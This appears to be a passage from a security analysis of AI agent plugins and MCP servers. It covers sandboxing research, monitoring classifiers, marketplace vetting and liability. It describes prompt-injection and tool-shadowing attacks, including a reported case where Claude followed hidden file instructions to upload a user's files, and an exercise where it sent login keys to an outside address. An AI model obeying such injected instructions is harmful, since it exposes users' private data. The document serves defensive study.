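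WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that run inside another program. A WebAssembly program starts with no access to files or the network and can use only the functions its host program provides. This suits small tools, but most existing MCP servers are written in JavaScript or Python and would need a version of that language's runtime inside the sandbox. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, released three prototypes, one based on WebAssembly, that run an agent's commands in a Linux sandbox that can access only the folders and network hosts the user allows. The prototypes show that this approach is practical for coding agents, but not yet how well it withstands attack.

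All of these barriers have trouble stopping data from leaving through a permitted destination. Cowork's proxy had to allow api.anthropic.com because the product needs Anthropic's service. An outside researcher put a file with hidden instructions in a user's folder, along with an access key for an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy let the files through because the address was approved. Anthropic fixed this by having a proxy reject any request to its service that doesn't carry the user's own session token.

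### Permissions declared in advance

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBound*, adapted the permission system of Android phones to MCP servers. It works as follows:

1. The server's developer lists the kinds of access it needs in a manifest, such as reading files or connecting to the internet.
2. When the agent starts the server, the user approves specifics, such as one folder and one web address.
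3. AgentBound runs the server in a container that has only this access.
4. If the server tries anything else, the attempt fails.

The second step matters because the general permissions are very coarse. In manifests that a language model wrote for 296 popular servers, 83.1% of servers needed to make outgoing connections and 74.1% needed to read files. At least 57% therefore needed both permissions, which are enough to steal files by reading them and sending them elsewhere. Coarse policies for web scripts had the same weakness.

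Bühler and colleagues report that 80.9% of the generated manifests were correct, but this figure is based on only 21 answers. They sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and most never replied. Seventeen accepted the manifest, four rejected it, and four were still discussing it and aren't counted in the percentage. The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests matched these on 96.5% of the individual permissions, but only 28 of the 48 were completely correct. Most errors were missing permissions, which would have blocked something the server needed to do.

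In tests on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, AgentBound stopped eight attacks, stopped part of a ninth and missed five. It blocked a fake Google Maps server, for instance, because the server tried to contact an address that wasn't Google's. The container delayed a server's start by up to about 0.4 seconds and each later operation by less than a thousandth of a second. The study didn't measure how many of the 296 servers still worked properly under their permissions.

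### Attacks that never leave the sandbox

One of the attacks that AgentBound missed was a case of shadowing, like the redirected emails in Invariant Labs' experiment. A server that provided the time had a description that redirected cryptocurrency transfers made with another server's wallet tool. The time server opened no forbidden file and did not contact any other system. The wallet server then made an ordinary transfer, which it had permission to do.

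A code sandbox can't stop this, because the model is what takes the harmful action. A tool's output can cause the same problem. For example, a tool that is only allowed to read web pages can return a sentence that causes the model to send an email with a different tool.

IsolateGPT, a research system by Wu, Roesner and colleagues, confines an agent's tools by giving each one a separate model context. Its team included the three researchers who had examined ChatGPT plugins in 2023.

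1. A central program called the hub receives the user's request and picks a tool.
2. A separate copy of the model handles that tool, with its own context and memory.
3. If one tool needs something from another, the request goes through the hub in a fixed format, and the user can refuse it.

The model that operates the wallet never reads the time server's description, so the description can't redirect a transfer. In the team's tests, for three quarters of requests, the extra work added less than 30% to the running time. Users have more requests to approve, though, and a tool can still misuse any data it legitimately receives.

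CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, tracks where data came from. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the latest invoice to the accountant.

1. A planning model, which sees the request but none of the emails, writes a short program: find the newest invoice, look up the accountant's address, send the invoice there.
2. A second model reads the emails and extracts the details. It can't call any tools.
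3. CaMeL runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and with who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a set of rules, and blocks the call or asks the user if they don't allow it.

An email containing "forward everything to this address" can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads it. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under prompt injection, while guaranteeing that its rules held, compared with 84% for the same agent without protection. The loss is modest, but somebody has to write the rules for each tool. The planning model also has to know which tools exist, so a poisoned tool description could affect the plan, though the rules would still apply to the data.

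The labels matter because simpler tracking is easy to evade. Badhe and colleagues point out that if a model summarises or paraphrases private data, a monitor that looks for the original text won't find it. CaMeL gives the summary the same restrictions as the data it came from.

A newer study, *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), tested related checks with live models and unmodified third-party MCP servers. In its system, each call needs permission for a particular resource, and an approval works only once. The study identifies three limits:

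- A model may ignore an injected instruction by itself, so a test with no successful attacks doesn't prove that the defence worked.
- Strict permissions can block a legitimate call whose details differ slightly from what the system expected.
- A check on a single call can't spot sensitive content inside an ordinary message to an approved destination.

### An email tool

An email tool shows how these defences fit together, because its normal job is to read private text and send text to other people. Suppose a shop owner installs a local email server for an agent. The tool has to read the inbox, connect to the shop's mail provider and send messages. Two things could go wrong:

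- The tool's author has added a line of code that sends a hidden copy of every message to the author, as in the fake Postmark server.
- A supplier sends an email with a hidden instruction to reply with the prices that rival suppliers have quoted.

A container that restricts the tool to the mail provider's address would not stop the hidden copies, because they also go to the provider, which delivers them to the tool's author like any other mail. Both attacks would also get past a permission list, because they need only "read mail" and "send mail", which the list would contain.

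A rule on recipients could allow mail only to addresses that the user has named or approved. A check on the agent's request would miss a case where the agent calls the tool to email the accountant and the tool then adds its author's address. Another program therefore has to inspect each message on its way from the tool to the mail provider, much as Anthropic's proxy now inspects requests to Anthropic's own service.

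The supplier's attack would still work, because the shop owner approved the supplier's address long ago. Stopping it requires a rule about data, such as one that prevents the agent from sending text from one supplier's emails to another supplier unless the user asks. CaMeL could enforce such a rule because it tracks which emails the prices came from.

| Protection | Stops the hidden copies? | Stops the supplier? |
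|---|---|---|
| Container that can reach only the mail provider | No | No |
| Permission to read and send mail | No | No |
| Separate context for each tool | No | No, because one tool both reads and sends |
| Recipient rule, checked on the agent's request | No | No |
| Recipient rule, checked on the outgoing message | Yes | No |
| Data rule, checked on the agent's request | No | Yes |

The shop owner therefore needs both of the last two checks. They add work, because every new customer's address needs approval, and so does forwarding a supplier's quote to a colleague. If the email server were remote and the shop owner had connected the mailbox to it, neither check would be enough, because the server's operator could read the mail on its own machines.

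### How carefully people approve

The simplest protection is to ask the user before each risky action. Claude Code originally did this, and Anthropic's usage data showed that people approved about 93% of the requests. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless, but Anthropic also found that they paid less attention the more requests they saw.

More direct evidence of missed dangers comes from a later Anthropic study. Hightower, who writes a newsletter on AI engineering, reports that people in the study caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated classifier caught 89%. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look.

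Anthropic found that experienced users let an agent's actions through automatically about twice as often as new users did, but also interrupted the agent more often while it was working.

Anthropic now uses the classifier, a second model that reviews actions, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones, for most of this job. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change in August for most individual and team plans, and the company extended it to most Claude apps in October. If the 89% is typical, that is a large improvement on tired humans, although one dangerous command in nine would still get through. Anthropic benefits because its agents can work longer without stopping, so an outside test would be useful.

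Such a classifier is also weaker when the user appears to have asked for the harmful action. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude a prompt that included instructions to read a file of login keys and send it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would reliably have prevented this. A malicious skill could succeed in the same way, because the user chose to install it and asked the agent to follow it.

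### Defaults in late 2026 and forecast 5

By October 2026, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all had a built-in sandbox, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Agenten-Sandbox*. But a built-in sandbox may be off, or may leave out third-party tools:

- **Claude Code** starts in auto mode in the terminal and in VS Code (Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*). Its sandbox is off by default, and local MCP servers stay outside even when the user turns it on. In the version Anthropic documented in May, if the sandbox couldn't start, Claude Code showed a warning and ran commands without it.
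- **Claude Cowork** runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, with local MCP servers outside.
- **Codex** enforces limits on files and network access that the user can adjust. Bolin (2026), in *Inside the Codex sandbox*, includes instructions for sandboxing an MCP server with a separate command, which suggests that this takes an extra step.

The fifth forecast was that most people would skip optional protections or use them in a weak form. It would fail if more than half chose the strict form, which for agents would be a sandbox that also contains the MCP servers. There seem to be no public figures on how many people set up such a sandbox or turn off the default protections, so nobody can test the forecast properly yet. It is probably right, because the strict form takes a lot of extra work and people readily approve requests.

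One reason for doubt is that a sandbox, unlike a strict security policy on a website, can make an agent more pleasant to use. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that Claude Code's sandbox cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. But auto mode now removes most of those requests without a sandbox, so users have less reason to turn one on.

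## Who gains and who pays in agent marketplaces

Whether tools get safer depends partly on who is harmed when one is malicious. On the web, site owners chose the scripts, but visitors bore much of the harm. A person who installs a tool for an agent usually bears more of the harm than a site owner did, but often can't judge the risk.

### What each party wants

Add-ons make an agent useful for jobs its maker never planned for. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released an agent called Harness in August 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，第三方插件增至3.5万个* (2026), Harness had 1.54 million daily users and about 35,000 third-party plugins by 4 November. About 60% of active users had made or installed at least one plugin. DeepSeek charges for the tokens the agent uses, so it earns more when a plugin gives the agent more work.

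DeepSeek plans an official marketplace and a support scheme that would reward plugin authors with tokens, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026). It hasn't published the scheme's rules. Rewarding authors by the number of installs would give them a reason to fake installs. On npm, a scheme that rewarded widely used projects led to tens of thousands of spam packages.

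Agent makers also lose goodwill when they restrict what an agent can do. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* reports that users complained when OpenClaw tightened its limits on workspaces.

Marketplaces want a large catalogue, and strict filtering shrinks it. In May 2026, ClawHub's automated review rated 25,504 of 67,453 skills suspicious. Blocking all of them would have removed 38% of the catalogue, including many harmless skills.

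A company with a product to sell can use a marketplace listing to reach customers. *How to list your MCP server in Claude Connectors Directory*, published by the workflow software maker Tallyfy, says "The connector is the distribution", using Anthropic's name for an MCP server in its directory. Someone who publishes a free skill gets much less from a listing and has little reason to maintain the skill for years.

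Employers gain from the work agents do, but the employee who installs a tool may not be the one who has to deal with a breach. The same can be true when a marketing department adds a script through a tag manager. The employer's customers, who didn't choose the tool, can also lose data. Someone who uses an agent at home bears more of the harm personally, although the agent may also have access to other people's emails.

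### What the marketplaces check

| Marketplace | Who can publish | Checks before listing |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub, before February 2026 | Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old | No security scan |
| ClawHub, late 2026 | Account holders, under a longer minimum age | Automated security checks, which a release must pass |
| OpenAI's directory | Verified people and organisations | Review, with automatic scans of skills |
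| Anthropic's directory | Paying Claude users who meet its conditions | Review against a published policy |
| Official MCP Registry | Anyone who proves control of the name they publish under | No scan of the server's code |
| DeepSeek Harness | Anyone, through GitHub and unofficial catalogues | None by DeepSeek; official marketplace planned |

ClawHub's early waiting period did little to stop attackers, because it applied only once per account and they could then publish dozens of skills. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 malicious skills on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February. *Clawhub Publish Howto*, a guide for publishers, gives a later minimum wait of 14 days, which has the same weakness.

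ClawHub also relied on user reports. It automatically hid any skill with more than three reports, and each user could have up to 20 reports open. Four accounts working together could have hidden 20 legitimate skills until a moderator restored them.

OpenClaw added security scanning in February, after reports that hundreds of malicious skills were circulating (Underhill, 2026, *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*). It said it would block skills that VirusTotal judged malicious, put a warning on suspicious ones and scan every active skill again each day. It also said the scan was "not a silver bullet". At first, the scan ran after a skill was published. Under the current rules in OpenClaw's *Publishing*, a new release stays out of search and can't be installed until it passes. If the checks time out or keep failing, ClawHub doesn't publish the release.

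The scans missed some malware. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked between February and May 2026. One contained a file that exceeded the scanners' size limits. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have rules against many of the attacks that researchers have demonstrated:

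- **Steering the model's choice.** OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* ban descriptions that tell the model to prefer one plugin over another, and tool names such as "pick_me" or "best".
- **Interfering with other tools.** Anthropic bans software that interferes with Claude's use of other tools unless the user wants it to, which covers the redirected emails in Invariant Labs' experiment.
- **Changing instructions after review.** Anthropic also bans skills and servers that direct Claude to fetch instructions from outside sources. AIR's test skill, with its replaceable web page, would have broken this rule.
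- **Hiding operations from reviewers.** OpenAI requires a separate entry for each operation that the model can call, so a developer can't get one general-purpose tool approved and add operations behind it later.

Both companies also ban plugins that serve adverts. If they enforce the ban, their directories should avoid the resale of ad space, which brought many scripts onto web pages from parties the site owners didn't know.

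Enforcing the rules is harder, especially for remote servers. Both companies ask developers to provide a test account with sample data if their server needs a login. A dishonest operator would know which account the reviewer was using and could make the server behave well only for that account. This would be easier than cloaking an advert, because an attacker who cloaks an advert has to guess who the reviewers are.

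Local code can also enter Anthropic's directory as part of a plugin. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic launches official Claude Code plugin directory on GitHub* (2026) reports that every submission to Anthropic's Claude Code directory goes through automated screening and that some earn a "Verified" badge through stricter human review. Anthropic still warns that listed plugins may load software it hasn't checked.

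The MCP Registry, the protocol's official catalogue of servers, leaves more of the vetting to others. Under its *Moderation Policy*, it removes only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. It verifies that publishers control the name they use, but relies on package registries and other marketplaces to scan the code. The name check would make it hard to pose as Postmark in the registry, but it wouldn't have stopped the fake Postmark server, which its developer uploaded to npm.

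DeepSeek leaves the most vetting to users. Its *Safe Use Policy* tells them to install only plugins from trusted sources that "have been reviewed". DeepSeek has no official marketplace, so users have to review a plugin themselves or find someone else who has. DeepSeek Harness also has an experimental feature that lets users add third-party catalogues (智东西's *DeepSeek Harness不可错过的12款神器！还有崔添翼推荐的* (2026)). DeepSeek has promised better plugin security, but many of its 1.54 million daily users probably can't inspect a plugin's code.

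### Who is liable

The platforms' contracts put most of the responsibility for a tool on its developer. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) make developers "solely responsible" for their apps and require them to indemnify OpenAI, which means covering OpenAI's costs if somebody sues it over the app. Anthropic requires a similar indemnity and accepts no duty to monitor the software it lists.

An indemnity is worth only as much as the developer can pay. It may be useful if the developer is an established company, but it is nearly worthless if the developer is an attacker using a false name.

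OpenAI's agreement with developers also caps its liability to them at $100. An injured user's claim against OpenAI depends instead on the user's own agreement with the company and on local law.

Data protection law may put some of the cost on companies that use agents. The British regulator fined Ticketmaster over a supplier's chatbot script, even though Ticketmaster blamed the supplier. A company whose agent leaked customers' data through a plugin would probably have trouble blaming the plugin's author.

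Consumers in the European Union will soon have another way to seek compensation. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a consumer doesn't have to prove negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it may not help someone if an attacker only copied their passwords. It also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a business, which probably includes many skills.

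No regulator, insurer or large buyer seems to have published requirements specifically for agent plugins, so there is no equivalent yet of the card industry's rules for payment pages. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of commercial software to check the outside components they build in, but most of its duties are due to apply only from December 2027. It is also unclear whether a plugin a user adds later would count as a component of the agent.

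Older rules already have some indirect influence. OpenAI bans apps from handling payment card data covered by the card industry's standard, or health records covered by American privacy law. It probably finds a ban easier than making thousands of developers comply with those rules. The ban applies only to apps on OpenAI's platform, so a skill from GitHub can still read a card number in a user's files.

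### Forecast 6

The sixth forecast was that defaults set by intermediaries would bring most of the improvement. So far, the protections that reach the most people come from agent makers and marketplaces. ClawHub's scans cover every skill in its catalogue, and Anthropic made its command classifier the default on most plans. Stricter protections, such as a sandbox that also contains MCP servers, still depend on each user.

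It is much less clear that these defaults have reduced successful attacks. Koi's first audit classed 12% of ClawHub's skills as malicious, while the marketplace's own review in May put the share at 0.3%. Scanning began between the two counts, but the catalogue also grew from 2,857 skills to 67,453. If all 341 malicious skills from the first count had stayed and attackers had added none, growth alone would have cut the share to 0.5%. The two reviews also used different methods.

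The forecast is therefore probably right about which protections spread, but nobody has measured whether they work. Defaults also protect only people who use the intermediary that sets them, so someone who installs a skill directly from GitHub gets no benefit from ClawHub's scans.

### Worse or better than the web

The strongest reason to expect worse outcomes is that agents' tools often have much more access than scripts in a browser. Harness plugins are an extreme case. *dshpkg*, a tool for checking these plugins, describes them as npm packages that can change the agent's behavior and run with access to the user's session, keys and files.

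Tools can also mislead the model through text, a danger that web scripts never posed. Agents can find and choose tools with little or no human involvement, so people have fewer chances to notice a suspicious name.

Unlike web scripts, most agent tools have to be installed, so ClawHub can hold back a bad release before any user gets it. Website visitors received whatever polyfill.io sent that day, and no one could stop it first. Being able to block a release is probably the most important advantage agent marketplaces have over web scripts, though it offers less protection against skills that fetch material later and remote servers that can change at any time.

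There are also far fewer agent makers than websites. One agent maker can fix a flaw for all its users, whereas the owners of tens of thousands of web pages never removed their polyfill.io tags. But users depend on the agent maker to act, and three months after AIR told the makers about Plugin4Shell, two of the four affected agents still had no fix.

Models can also inspect code and instructions. Anthropic's classifier already catches far more dangerous commands than people do, but attackers can use models too.

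Total harm is the number of victims multiplied by the average loss, so attacks through agent tools could have fewer victims than attacks through web scripts and still do more harm. For example, an attack that costs 1,000 agent users £1,000 each does as much harm as one that costs a million web visitors £1 each. On current evidence, the loss per victim is likely to be higher for agent users because agent tools have wider access, but there are no reliable victim counts for estimating the total.

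### Extensions, app stores and npm

Browser extensions, mobile apps and npm packages are also precedents for agent plugins, because they are code from strangers that people choose to install. Each has a somewhat different record.

Browser extensions arrive as packages from a central store and have to request permissions. Guan found few mistaken script addresses in extensions, mainly because developers shipped local copies of scripts. Among remote scripts alone, the share open to attack was about the same as on websites. The local copies contained old code, and nearly 22% of extensions had libraries with known vulnerabilities. Central stores also have trouble keeping bad extensions out. Koc and colleagues cite research showing that many rule-breaking extensions resemble ones the store had already vetted and remain available after discovery.

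If agents follow this precedent, expired domains and mistyped addresses will be a minor problem, while outdated copies will be common.

Mobile app stores review apps centrally, and the phone confines each app to a sandbox. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2021) studied records from 12 million Android devices. About 0.6% of the apps installed from Google's Play store were malicious or otherwise unwanted, compared with about 3.2% from other app markets. Play still supplied about two thirds of all unwanted installs because it supplied 87% of installs overall.

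This precedent suggests that reviewed directories will be several times safer than open ones, though the largest directory may still deliver most of the malware. The precedent is probably too optimistic for skills and local servers, which often run without the kind of sandbox that phones use to isolate apps.

npm lets almost anyone publish packages, which normally run with the user's permissions and depend on one another. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) found that installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. If agent tools followed the same model, agents would rely on long chains of indirect trust, and attackers would often get in by stealing a maintainer's login.

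OpenAI's and Anthropic's directories are closest to app stores, while DeepSeek's plugins are npm packages. ClawHub began with open publishing like npm's and has since added checks more like an extension store's. For remote MCP servers, the web script is still a better comparison than any of these, because the operator can change what the server sends on every request.

### What would favour one precedent over another

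Several measurements would help to separate them:

- **Malicious tools per thousand in reviewed and open catalogues.** A rate several times lower in the reviewed ones would favour app stores. Researchers would have to use the same scanner on both.
- **How malicious code arrives.** If it usually comes through a package that a plugin depends on, or through a maintainer's stolen login, that would favour npm. The worm that Mandiant reported in September 2026 fits this pattern, but it is only one case and began with an ordinary package.
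- **The age of installed tools.** If most users run copies with known flaws long after a fix is available, extensions would be the better guide. Automatic updates in Claude Code and Codex make this less likely for plugins than for skills that people copy by hand.
- **Changes without an installation or update.** If most successful attacks come from remote servers or linked pages that changed after approval, agents are repeating the web's history more closely than that of any store.

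Researchers could make the first comparison now, since most of the catalogues are public. The other three need records of real attacks or of what users have installed, and agent makers and security companies hold most of those records.
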